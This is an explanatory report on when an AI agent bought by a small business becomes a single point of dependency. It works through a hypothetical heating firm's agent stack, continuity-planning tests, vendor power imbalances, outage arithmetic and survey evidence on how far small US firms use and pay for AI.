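# AI agents as single points of dependency in small businesses

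## AI agents in a small business and what they run on

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out multi-step work by using other programs. Small businesses (here, firms with fewer than 100 staff) have begun to buy agents from outside companies to handle customer enquiries, scheduling, invoicing and bookkeeping. Owners have long had to ask whether the business could carry on without a key employee or a sole supplier, and the same question now applies to the agent. An agent is a single point of dependency if losing it stops essential work and the business cannot replace it before serious harm follows.

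A hypothetical heating firm has an owner, an office manager and seven technicians, and takes in $4,000 a day. It pays a monthly subscription for an agent that answers enquiries, books jobs, sends invoices and reconciles the books by matching the firm's record of money in and out against the bank's. The office manager did all of this before the firm had the agent.

### From an email to a ledger entry

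On a Tuesday evening, a customer emails the heating firm to say that the boiler has stopped and ask if somebody could come on Thursday. The email triggers the agent product, which sends the text to a language model along with the firm's standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a customer search or a calendar lookup. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so it returns a short piece of text requesting one of the tools. The product runs that tool and sends the result back to the model, which then produces the next request. This loop repeats until the task is complete or the agent reaches a step that needs a person's approval.

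The agent's first request retrieves the customer's record and the age of the boiler, and its second retrieves the technicians' free hours on Thursday. The agent offers ten o'clock, the customer accepts, and the agent enters the job in the calendar. Once the technician marks the job complete, the agent prepares an invoice from the price list and sends it with a payment link. Two days later the card payment reaches the bank, minus the card processor's fee. The agent matches the deposit to the invoice and enters both the sale and the fee in the ledger.

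A chatbot given a customer's email requesting an appointment would write a reply but leave the calendar unchanged. Ordinary automation could make the booking, but only by following steps someone had set up in advance. For example, a web form with a date field can feed a calendar, but it can't handle a customer's reply that Thursday no longer works and the boiler is at her mother's house. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a framework paper on small and medium-sized companies, places agents between the two, in tasks too variable for scripted automation and too operational for a chatbot. It also distinguishes agents from copilots, which assist a person who is still doing the task.

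Researchers tend to define agents more narrowly than sellers do. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires a system to keep information from one interaction to the next, make multi-step plans, use outside tools, and be able to act without a person approving each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 prominent products. To be included, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, and to change things as well as read them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model picks the next step. It uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps and the software calls the model only at certain points.

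Many of the products small firms buy as agents are partly workflows in that sense. The difference matters little to the heating firm, because it would lose the same bookings if either kind stopped.

### The layers underneath

The task passes through five layers between the customer's email and the ledger entry, and the heating firm does not fully control any of them.

| Layer | What it does for the boiler job | Who controls it |
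|---|---|---|
| Agent product | Holds the instructions, triggers, approval settings and stored context | The vendor; the firm adjusts the settings the vendor offers |
| Language model | Interprets the email and produces each next request | The model provider |
| Cloud computers | Run the product, the model and most of the connected programs | Cloud companies, under contract to the vendor or the model provider |
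| Connectors | Let the agent read and change the calendar, payments and accounts | Whoever built each connector; the firm grants and withdraws access |
| The firm's records | Customer list, calendar, invoices, ledger | The firm owns them; software companies store most of them |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar division in its writing on agent safety (model, surrounding software, tools, environment) and argues that an agent's behaviour depends on all of these together. Whether the agent runs at all also depends on them. To take invented figures, if each of the five layers were available 99.5 percent of the time and failed independently, all five would be available together about 97.5 percent of the time, leaving the agent unavailable for a total of roughly nine days a year.

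The vendor sells the agent product to the business, and the model provider runs the language model underneath it. Anthropic is both when it sells Claude directly to a small firm. Most vendors have to get the model from another company. In their index of 30 agent products, Staufer and colleagues found that only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models, while most products relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Nine of the 30 let customers choose among providers. HubSpot, which sells customer-records software, ran its Breeze agents only on OpenAI models. The index describes the market at the end of 2025 and excludes products built for a single field, so it is indirect evidence about products such as a booking agent for plumbers.

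An owner may not know which company provides the model behind an AI tool. Jobber sells scheduling and invoicing software to trades firms. In *AI and Security*, MollyT's thread on Jobber's customer forum, another customer reported finding OpenAI on Jobber's list of subcontractors and had heard that the AI was too integrated to turn off on their account. Jobber's support staff replied with an email address for privacy questions. This is one customer's report, but the privacy terms quoted in the thread apply to users generally. Under those terms, users agree that outside providers may handle information from the AI tools under the providers' own terms.

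The cloud layer is harder to see. Intuit makes QuickBooks, an accounting program that many of these agents connect to. In its *Q2 Fiscal 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, Intuit warned that it does not have backup for all of its systems, that it designed much of its software to run on public clouds, and that customers might lose access to some products if one of those clouds became unavailable. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves, so this one shows that Intuit relies on public clouds but not how often that causes problems.

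Without connectors, the agent could do little more than a chatbot. NIST, the US standards agency, says the real-world usefulness of agents is limited by their ability to work with external systems and internal data. The heating firm needs at least four connectors, for email, calendar, card processing and accounting, and each brings in another company. Anthropic tells users that connected services process data on their own infrastructure and under their own terms. Custom connectors, which customers add themselves, run from Anthropic's cloud even when the agent program runs on the customer's computer. Where no ready-made connector exists, a firm can use Zapier, a company that links programs together. Zapier's *Subprocessors* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the company's suppliers, so a connector can depend on a company that the agent already depends on.

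The firm owns its records but keeps few of them in its office. Some of the firm's knowledge is also stored in the agent product. Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin* describes a set-up routine that collects information about the business and saves it for every later task. Owners can then correct the agent's work and have it save the corrections, so the stored instructions fit the firm more closely over time.

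### What sellers offer small firms

Anthropic launched Claude for Small Business in May 2026 as an add-on to its desktop program, Claude Cowork. Anthropic's directory entry, *Small Business*, lists 43 ready-made workflows and 37 connectors, including QuickBooks, Xero, Stripe, PayPal and Google Workspace. One workflow checks the books against the payment processors at month-end and prepares a file for the accountant. Another answers new enquiries on nights and weekends, offers real meeting times, and logs the enquiries in the customer records. Most owners who use the product run businesses of fewer than ten people, according to Anthropic's *Claude for small business*, and subscriptions run month to month. Most workflows also accept a spreadsheet, so a firm can still use them when a connector is missing.

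To connect a program, the owner signs in and gives Claude permission to read and possibly change the data there, within the limits of the owner's account. On the multi-user plans, Anthropic lets the account owner set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". The heating firm could therefore let the agent search email but block it from sending any.

Every workflow starts in approval mode, in which the agent prepares the work and nothing goes out until the owner approves it. Claude sets up payroll, but the owner submits it, and Claude files nothing on the owner's behalf. The owner also decides on prices and contracts. Once an owner trusts a workflow, it can run on a schedule. Part of the advertised benefit depends on this, because the agent can answer a 9 p.m. enquiry before morning only if nobody has to approve the answer overnight.

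Jobber's Receptionist works within limits the owner sets in advance, since an owner can hardly approve each sentence of a phone call. It answers calls and texts, takes requests, and books, moves or cancels appointments. The owner chooses which of these actions to enable and which words, such as "emergency", bring in a person, by transferring the call or texting a named member of staff. The add-on costs $29 a month for 30 conversations and $0.79 for each one after that. It requires a phone number issued through Jobber, but a firm can keep its existing number and forward calls. A competing product from Housecall Pro also answers calls and books jobs. It is one of five AI "teammates" that owners cannot currently switch on or off individually.

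Koch and Wellbrock's ladder of autonomy, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (full autonomy), helps compare these products. Claude's default setting corresponds to level 3, at which an agent uses tools with human approval. The Receptionist with automatic booking turned on is closer to level 4, at which the agent handles standard cases and passes exceptions to a person. Koch and Wellbrock advise smaller companies to aim for levels 2 to 4, though they base this on existing studies and have not tested it in the field.

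Intuit supplies the bookkeeping end of the chain, and it has given agents more power over the accounts. It announced in *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* that customers can create, send and delete invoices from inside Claude or ChatGPT, where some earlier functions could only read data. Running payroll that way is still to come. Intuit also has its own agents inside QuickBooks. In Intuit's example, one receives an emailed request for a quote on 300 square metres of hardwood floor, marks it as a promising lead and drafts a reply for the owner to review. *Learn about Accounting Agent features* describes another, which groups the bank transactions it has classified with high confidence so that the owner can check and post them with one click. It posts a few kinds automatically, such as wages that QuickBooks Payroll has already paid. A firm could therefore buy agents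 for every step of the boiler job today, from one seller or several, and choose how many steps to approve.

### Why size matters

A large company buying an agent can negotiate notice periods and service guarantees, but the heating firm has to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without. It has no IT staff to try out a second product or to notice that a connector has quietly stopped working. Koch and Wellbrock list the minimum controls a smaller company should have, including a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, an audit trail, an incident process and a kill switch. In a firm of nine, all of that falls to the owner or the office manager on top of their other work, and the office manager is also the only person who has ever run the bookings and the accounts.

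Small firms also tend to hold little cash. Five working days without bookings or invoices would delay or lose up to $20,000 of the heating firm's takings, while nine people's wages would still be due.

*What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI* (Ochman, 2026), by Anthropic's head of US small business, describes a five-person trucking compliance firm in Tennessee whose core software vendor gave it 30 days' notice. The staff rebuilt the system themselves with Claude, and the error rate in their fuel tax filings fell from 7 percent to zero. Anthropic sells Claude and would be unlikely to publicise firms that failed to rebuild in time. Still, the case shows that a small firm can be a month away from losing its main system, and that AI can help it recover faster.

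### Three claims

There are three main arguments for thinking that an agent could become a single point of dependency for a firm like this.

The lock-in claim is that switching vendors becomes more expensive, slower and more disruptive as a firm's instructions, history and habits build up inside one vendor's product. Eventually the firm stays with a vendor it would otherwise leave, and has no practical alternative if the price doubles or the service ends.

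Concentration describes how few companies the products depend on. If many vendors rely on the same model providers and clouds, one failure could stop the heating firm's enquiries, bookings and invoices on the same morning. It could also stop the rival product the owner had in mind as a backup, and the agents of thousands of other businesses, which would all be looking for help at the same time.

The third claim is about loss of in-house competence. An office manager who no longer books jobs or reconciles accounts may gradually lose the ability to do so, to spot the agent's mistakes, or to explain the work to a replacement. The firm could then have all its records intact but nobody able to take over the work.

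## When reliance becomes a single point of dependency

An agent is a single point of dependency when three conditions all hold: the work it does is essential, no substitute is ready, and recovery takes longer than the business can wait. How much a firm uses the agent doesn't determine this, since a firm can use one all day and lose little when it stops, or use one for twenty minutes a month and face a penalty the first time it fails.

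### The three tests

Work is essential if the business cannot go on for long without it, whatever the work costs. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, judged how critical a resource is by whether an organisation could keep functioning without it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, points out that a resource can be critical even if it makes up a tiny share of an organisation's costs.

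A substitute is ready only if someone can start using it straight away. That person needs access to the records, knowledge of the work and enough time to do it. The heating firm's office manager may remember how to book a job but not have the password to the calendar. A rival product that the owner has read about but never set up isn't ready either.

In continuity planning, the "maximum tolerable period of disruption" is the time it takes for the harm from a stoppage to become unacceptable. Mid Sussex District Council's *Business Continuity Policy Appendix A* reproduces the term from ISO 22301, the international standard on business continuity. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has a similar measure for the firms it supervises, called *impact tolerance*, which marks the point at which further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or put the financial system at risk. NIST's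 *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* tells planners to estimate the effects of an outage before they choose a backup.

The heating firm could make the same estimate for each job the agent does. The times below are invented.

| Function | How long the firm can wait | What sets the limit | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering enquiries | A few hours in winter | A customer without heat calls another firm | The owner's mobile phone |
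| Scheduling | Until the next morning | Technicians need addresses for their first jobs | A printed copy of the week's calendar |
| Invoicing | About a week | Wages fall due | A price list and an invoice template |
| Reconciling the books | About a month | The accountant needs the month-end file | A spreadsheet and the bank statement |

On these figures, the firm would lose customers during a two-day outage unless the owner took over by phone, but it could send the invoices on the third day without harm. The same product can therefore be a single point of dependency for one function and not for another.

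If a firm gets *n* days' notice that its agent will stop, and can wait *w* days after it stops, the firm has *n* + *w* days to resume the work by some other means. In a sudden outage, *n* is zero. The Tennessee trucking compliance firm that lost its core software had 30 days, which was enough.

The tests for a substitute and for recovery overlap, since both concern how soon the work restarts. They are worth separating because the firm can prepare a substitute itself but usually has to wait for the vendor to repair the agent.

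### Heavy use, lock-in and single points of failure

The amount of work that goes through an agent is a poor guide to the harm a firm would suffer if the agent stopped. Lock-in is the cost of leaving the vendor, and it can be high when that harm is low, or the reverse. A firm with six years of history in a reconciliation tool may find it very expensive to move, yet manage without the tool for a month. Another firm may pay month to month for a booking agent and be free to leave, but have nobody to answer customers if the agent fails.

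Engineers use the phrase "single point of failure" for a component whose failure stops the whole system because nothing else can take over. They can find one from a diagram of the system, without knowing how much a stoppage would matter. A single point of dependency also covers losses that involve no technical failure. For example, a vendor may suspend the firm's account over an expired card while the agent itself still works.

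NIST's guide similarly distinguishes contingency planning, which normally covers the recovery of an information system, from continuity planning, which covers the organisation's ability to carry on its critical functions. For example, a heating firm can keep taking bookings on paper for two days while its system is down.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent answers 40 emails a day and the office manager could take over within an hour. The work is essential and the firm uses the agent constantly, but a substitute is ready, so the agent is not a single point of dependency as long as outages are short. At six minutes an email, the manager would need four hours a day. The manager could find those hours for a day or two by putting off other work, but probably not for a month, and not if the same outage also stops scheduling and invoicing.

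An agent that prepares one payroll filing a month does far less work, but the law sets its deadline. If the agent fails ten days before the filing is due, the owner has time to call an accountant, but if it fails on the due date, the owner has only a few hours. A firm that always files on the last day can miss the deadline because of a day-long outage, while a firm that files a week early is at risk only if the outage lasts more than a week. The firm can therefore remove most of this dependency by filing early, without buying anything.

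In the third case, only the owner knows the discount for landlords, the extra charge for a boiler in an attic, and which customers must pay up front. Nobody else can quote for a job, so the owner is a single point of dependency. Once the agent has recorded this information, the firm has a second source for it and depends less on the owner. But if the agent applies every supplier's price increase over the next two years, the owner may no longer know the current prices, and the only complete list may be in the vendor's product. Saving a copy of the list to a spreadsheet each month would protect the firm in both situations.

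### A small customer and its vendor

How quickly the firm recovers depends partly on the vendor, and one small customer has little influence over a vendor. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, provided the standard way to analyse this. In his account, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things B can provide, and falls with how easily A could get them elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts as well, so an alternative that is expensive to reach reduces dependence less. Emerson then equated each side's power with the other side's dependence:

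Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The difference between the two is A's power advantage. Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left open how the two parts of dependence combine, so an owner can't calculate a score from the equations but can use them to decide what to examine. Suppose the heating firm's vendor has 20,000 customers, each paying $100 a month. The firm provides 0.005 percent of the vendor's revenue, and a day's new sign-ups could replace it. The firm uses the product to book $4,000 of work a day, so nearly all the dependence is on the firm's side.

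The imbalance can grow without the firm changing anything. Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with. He predicts that if one of them makes another friend, that child will slowly come to dominate the other. A heating firm that bought its agent from a start-up with 30 customers could probably reach the founder by phone. It would lose that access once the start-up had 20,000 customers, even if the firm's own use of the product had not changed.

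Power in this sense can exist without being used, and it becomes visible only when the stronger side asks for something the weaker side would rather refuse, such as a higher price. An outage is different because the vendor doesn't want one either. If all 20,000 customers lose service, the vendor has a strong reason to restore it quickly, because it depends on them collectively. It has much less reason to fix a broken connector that affects only the heating firm, so the firm could wait longer for that repair than for the end of a general outage.

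Pfeffer and Salancik applied Emerson's account to organisations. On Nienhüser's reading, they added that managers act on what they notice, so they may overlook a dependence, and that a relationship between two organisations also depends on others around it. Both points apply to an owner who doesn't know which model provider the vendor uses. Nienhüser also writes that, in this theory, the strongest are those who control critical resources and need nothing in return. The textbook chapter by Scott and Davis quotes Pfeffer and Salancik on the advantages of size, which include more time to recognise a threat and adapt to it. In terms of the three tests, a large company can usually wait longer.

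Emerson listed four ways to reduce an imbalance. The heating firm could need less from the vendor by taking some work back, find another supplier, or try to make itself more valuable to the vendor, perhaps as a showcase customer, although few of the vendor's 20,000 customers can do that. It could also join with other customers, but Scott and Davis note that American trade associations are much less influential than those in most of Western Europe, which limits that option for a US firm. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its own values until the demands hurt less. An owner who comes to see each price rise as normal may feel more comfortable, but the firm still depends on the vendor as much as before.

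Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Nienhüser concluded that it was well confirmed. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, were more cautious about the original studies of mergers and shared board members, which used data on whole industries, because a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms within them. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, discuss the worry, for which they cite Pfeffer himself, that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. Much of the research also concerns responses that a nine-person firm cannot use, such as buying the supplier. The theory is therefore more useful here for describing the imbalance than for predicting what a vendor will do.

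### How the hours add up

Moving four functions to one agent need not increase the total time lost. Suppose the heating firm handles enquiries, scheduling, invoicing and bookkeeping by four separate means that fail independently. If each is available for 99.5 percent of a 2,000-hour working year, each function is down for 10 hours. If a single agent with the same availability does all four jobs, each function still loses 10 hours, but all four are down at the same time.

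| In a 2,000-hour year | Four separate means | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each function is down | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| At least one function is down | 39.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Two or more are down together | 18 minutes | 10 hours |
| All four are down together | Under a hundredth of a second | 10 hours |

The agent does better on one of these measures. With separate means, at least one function is out of order for nearly 40 hours a year, four times as long as with the agent. An owner who finds every fault equally disruptive, however many functions it stops, would prefer the agent.

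The result changes if the office manager can cover one function by hand, but only one at a time. Counting one function stopped for one hour as one function-hour, separate means leave about 0.3 function-hours of work undone a year, because there is almost always just one function to cover. With the agent, three of the four functions go uncovered for all 10 hours, or 30 function-hours. The agent therefore leaves about a hundred times as much work undone, although it is as reliable as each of the means it replaced. The true ratio would be smaller because real systems are less independent than this, and all four separate means might rely on the same office internet connection.

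The agent's 99.5 percent was also generous, given the layers it runs on. Suppose the agent product, the language model and the connectors are each available 99.5 percent of the time, and the cloud 99.9 percent. If they fail independently, all four are available together for

0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.984

of the year. That is about 98.4 percent, which leaves the agent down for 32 working hours. With failures this rare, the owner can get nearly the same answer by adding the hours each layer loses: 10 + 10 + 10 + 2. The sum also shows where an improvement would help. Raising one of the weaker layers to 99.9 percent would save the firm about eight hours a year, while a perfect cloud would save only two.

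An agent can also depend on other programs. *Microsoft's Outlook Outage Exposes Tech Dependencies CFOs Aren't Pricing In* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported a worldwide outage of Microsoft's email service in November. An agent that starts work when an Outlook email arrives would have had nothing to act on, even if everything else it depended on was working. A second agent product would add protection only to the extent that it doesn't fail at the same time as the first.

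These are averages, so they don't show whether the firm could wait out a particular outage. Thirty-two hours a year could be 64 half-hour interruptions, which most customers would never notice, or one stoppage of four working days in January. An owner comparing vendors needs to know the longest outage as well as the percentage, though neither figure covers the possibility that a service closes permanently.

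### The weak points small firms already have

A small firm that depends on an agent may previously have depended just as heavily on one owner, bookkeeper or IT contractor. At the heating firm, the office manager did all four jobs. The fair comparison is with that arrangement, because nearly every nine-person firm has weak points.

Research on the loss of key people shows that the existing risk is serious. The closest parallel to a temporary outage is a chief executive's hospital stay, which Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied in *Do CEOs Matter?*. According to a summary by INSEAD, Bennedsen's business school, they used data on nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 and compared the year of the illness with earlier years under the same chief executive. A stay of five to seven days cut profitability by 7 percent that year. That is far more than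 the stay's share of the working year, since a week is only about 2 percent of it, although some of the executives probably needed further weeks to recover at home.

Bennedsen and colleagues found no similar effect when other senior executives were in hospital, and INSEAD estimates that a chief executive's hospital stay costs a firm more than twice as much as a subordinate manager's. This weakens the comparison with the heating firm, because its agent took over the office manager's work, not the owner's.

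The death of a founder or early employee does much more damage. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* (2021) summarises a comparison of 25,000 American start-ups that had such a death with 25,000 similar firms that did not. After the death, revenue was 31 percent lower and employment 15 percent lower, and some of the harm lasted at least a decade. The effect on employment was twice as large in founding teams of five or fewer. Becker and Hvide studied nearly 1,500 deaths among entrepreneurs in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*. Small start-ups often did not survive, and sales at larger ones fell by about 60 percent.

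Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* describes how Becker and Hvide checked whether an abrupt change of leadership explained those losses. They compared the deaths of founders who ran their own firms with the deaths of chief executives hired from outside. The founders' deaths did much more harm, which suggests that the firms had lost something particular to the founder. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, using US tax data on 11 million firms. At firms whose earnings are taxed as the owners' personal income, profits fell by three-quarters after the owner retired or died early, though that study concentrated on top earners, whose firms are mostly larger than the heating firm.

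These studies establish that small firms already depend heavily on individuals. They are a poor guide to how much a firm loses when an AI agent stops working, because a firm that loses its founder also loses customer relationships and judgement that a booking agent never had. The loss of a bookkeeper or an IT contractor would be the better comparison, but none of the studies measures it separately.

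The firm and its office manager depend on each other, because the manager needs the wages, but the agent's vendor hardly needs the firm. A manager who resigns will also usually work a notice period and may train a successor. An agent, however, does not fall ill or retire, and the owner can have it write down how the firm does things, which busy employees seldom have time to do.

Whether the agent adds to the existing risk or reduces it depends on whether the work can continue with only the agent or only the manager. Suppose the manager is off sick for five days (40 working hours) a year, and the agent is down for the 32 hours calculated above. If either can do the work alone and their absences are unrelated, the work stops only when both are unavailable, for about 40 minutes a year. If the agent prepares everything, the manager must approve it, and the manager can no longer do the job unaided,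 the work stops whenever either is unavailable. The firm then loses about 71 hours a year, compared with 40 before it bought the agent.

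## How much small businesses have handed to AI so far

Published estimates of the share of US small businesses that use AI vary from 18 to 88 percent, mainly because researchers asked different questions of different firms. None asked directly whether a firm could keep operating without its AI.

The heating firm could count as an AI user in four different situations. The office manager might have used a free chatbot to reword an advert. The firm might pay $20 a month for a chatbot subscription. It might have an agent that books jobs without waiting for approval. Or it might be unable to book jobs when that agent is down, and only in this last case is the agent a single point of dependency. Far fewer firms pay for AI than say they use it, and probably fewer still let it act for them.

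### Trying AI

The lowest estimate of AI use comes from the largest and most representative sample. The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, uses a supplement on AI that ran with this survey from November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of those firms, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, most commonly sales and marketing, strategy, and IT.

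This result mostly reflects small firms, since 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 staff, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note. About 117,000 businesses answered the supplement, a response rate of around 10 percent, according to a National Academies presentation. With that many answers, chance hardly affects the estimate, but it could still be off if AI users were more or less likely than other firms to reply.

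The Census rate has risen since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the survey, shows it rising from 17.3 percent of all firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison averaged the latest six surveys by firm size. The rate was between 21 and 24 percent for each size group below 50 staff, 28 percent for firms with 50 to 99, and 41 percent for those with 250 or more. Much of the growth among the smallest firms seems to be recent, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 staff between December 2025 and May 2026.

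The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and 10 percent of firms said yes that September. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17.3 percent, as EIG, a US policy research group, reported. Under the old wording the rate had been rising by about a third of a percentage point a month, on Allen's figures, so nearly all of the jump came from the new question. The heating firm could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November, because sending invoices is a business function but not part of repairing boilers.

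In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to change the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering yes barely changed and was 25.0 percent by the start of November. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9 percent of firms were unsure, up from Allen's figure of 10 to 11 percent for late 2025, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. Even if every unsure firm did use AI, the total would be only about 39 percent.

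The 12 regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found a much higher figure. In autumn 2025 they surveyed 6,525 firms with 1 to 499 staff, and 46 percent were using AI, according to Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026). The questionnaire, Fed Small Business' *2025 Small Business Credit Survey* (2025), asks whether the business "or any of its employees" currently uses AI for work, and tells owners to include features of software they already have. A firm therefore counts as using AI even if only one technician uses a chatbot on his phone for work. The sample was also not random. The AI questions were in an optional section at the end, and about 81 percent of firms continued to it, according to Fed Small Business' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026). Making the section optional probably didn't distort the result much, because the invitation mentioned only "special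 topics", which had no particular appeal to AI users.

Banks and business groups report even higher figures. These appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026), Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026), and a Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council survey described in Steidler's *Small Business Doubling Down on AI*.

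| Source | Who answered | When | Who ran it | Use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | National sample of firms | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | US Census Bureau | 18% |
| Fed Small Business | 6,525 firms with 1 to 499 staff | Sept to Nov 2025 | The 12 Federal Reserve Banks | 46% |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Small businesses nationwide | Published Oct 2026 | A business lobby | 66% |
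| Goldman Sachs | 1,256 participants in its own programme | Jan to Feb 2026 | A college and a polling firm, for the bank | 76% |
| Chase | About 700 owners | July 2026 | The bank | 83% |
| Steidler | Small businesses | Oct 2025 | A small-business advocacy group | 88% |

Most of the organisations near the bottom of this table have an interest in the result. The Chamber reports in the same document that six in ten small businesses worry about the cost of differing state privacy and AI laws, and Goldman Sachs reports strong support for a bill that would direct federal agencies to help small firms adopt AI. Who answered the surveys probably matters more. Goldman Sachs surveyed owners who had joined its 10,000 Small Businesses programme, and people who sign up for help with running a business are likely to try new tools sooner than most. Allen also suspects that senior leaders now feel some pressure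 to say they use AI.

Some headline figures on AI use count employees instead of firms. Imagine ten firms, nine with five staff each and one with 200. If only the large firm uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use it, but 82 percent of employees work at a firm that does. Allen compares the Census estimate of 18 percent with an estimate of 78 percent from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. Allen attributes much of the gap to this kind of weighting and to the larger firms in the Atlanta sample. The count of firms is the right measure for a question about nine-person firms.

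Some owners use AI without choosing to. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) draws on more than 8,500 replies to the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey, in which owners described their AI use in their own words. One owner complained that a bookkeeping program inserts AI and that "the user is unable to disable the feature". Others denied using AI and then described using it, including one who wrote "Not really" before mentioning automatic suggestions in marketing materials. A plumbing and heating company described its plans, writing that it could see AI playing a key role in several areas of the business. Features like the one in the bookkeeping program raise the count of AI users without making a firm much more dependent, because the owner can usually enter the transactions by hand in the same program. Losing the whole program would be far worse, but firms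 faced that risk before it contained any AI.

### Paying for it

Bank records can show whether a firm has paid for AI without relying on the owner's memory or anyone's definition of "use". For *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026), JPMorganChase searched the payments of 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts for more than 500 AI tools. By the end of 2025, 17.7 percent of the firms had paid for AI at least once, up from 5.2 percent in 2023. The share was 26.1 percent among firms with employees, but only 8.9 percent in construction, the category that covers most heating contractors.

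These figures are cumulative, so a firm that bought one month of a chatbot in 2023 and then cancelled still counts. Single-year shares are lower. In 2025, 12 percent of firms paid for generative AI, which includes chatbots and was by far the most common purchase. Regular payers outnumbered sporadic ones by about 1.7 to 1.

The median paying firm spent only about $28 a month on AI in 2025, roughly the price of one basic chatbot subscription, and a quarter of paying firms spent $20 or less. Nearly three-quarters (72.5 percent) bought a single AI service, while 9.4 percent bought three or more. The typical paying firm therefore had no second AI product to switch to, but a business that uses a chatbot for adverts and letters would not need one, because it can write them without AI.

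Low spending is weak evidence of low dependence, however. Jobber's Receptionist starts at $29 a month, almost exactly the median payment, and it could be the only thing answering the heating firm's calls on a winter night. JPMorganChase's method would probably miss it, because the researchers excluded AI features inside other software and the payment would go to Jobber, a scheduling company. They also excluded free tools. The records are therefore good evidence of how many firms have bought a standalone AI tool, but they may leave out many of the agents that do a small firm's routine work.

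More recent card data are consistent with this. In July 2026, about 16 percent of Chase's small-business customers with any card spending paid for an AI tool by business card, up from less than 1 percent at the start of 2023. Most of them spent $50 or less that month. In the same month, 83 percent of the owners Chase surveyed were using AI. The survey included owners who bank elsewhere, and some customers will have paid with personal cards, but the fivefold gap still suggests that many users rely on free versions or on features included in other software. Chase interprets the gap the same way.

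Intuit's *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) found a similar pattern in different payment records. In those records, 12 percent of US businesses paid for dedicated AI tools at some point between 2021 and 2025, and most were still paying a year later. Intuit, which sells AI agents, presents the continued payments as a sign of commitment. They probably are, though some businesses may have forgotten to cancel a $20 subscription.

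### Letting an agent act

There is much less evidence about agents, partly because the large surveys don't distinguish agents that act from chatbots that draft. The Federal Reserve's list of tasks includes "customer service (e.g., chatbots or responding to customer emails)". A firm whose manager pastes emails into a chatbot and edits the replies would select that category, as would a firm whose agent answers customers unsupervised. The list puts scheduling under "individual productivity", together with taking notes.

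The Census working paper reports that 66 percent of AI users use AI only to augment tasks, meaning it helps a person who still does the work. The remaining third would be about 6 percent of all firms, or 8 percent if the base is the slightly larger group whose workers use AI in their own tasks. Some of these firms will be using ordinary automation, so the share with a true agent is probably smaller.

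The tasks also differ from those in the heating firm's office. Among AI users in the Federal Reserve survey, 83 percent used it for writing or marketing, 61 percent for individual productivity, and 51 percent for planning or analysis. A delay in most of this work would annoy the owner but would not stop a heating firm from repairing its customers' boilers.

The most direct survey of agents comes from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. TechInformed reports that Upwork surveyed 750 US business leaders, including 195 at companies with 10 to 99 staff. Of those 195, 32 percent called agents mission-critical to company strategy, and 62 percent were very or extremely confident about handing them high-stakes tasks.

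The 32 percent is about 62 people. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be between six and seven percentage points either way. The phrase "mission-critical to company strategy" is also ambiguous, since a leader can believe that the company's future lies with agents before a single one is in service. When Upwork asked about particular uses, it found many firms still at the pilot stage:

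- 41 percent were piloting agents for decision support
- 36 percent were piloting them for information retrieval
- 34 percent were piloting them for workflow automation, and the same share for multistep planning across systems

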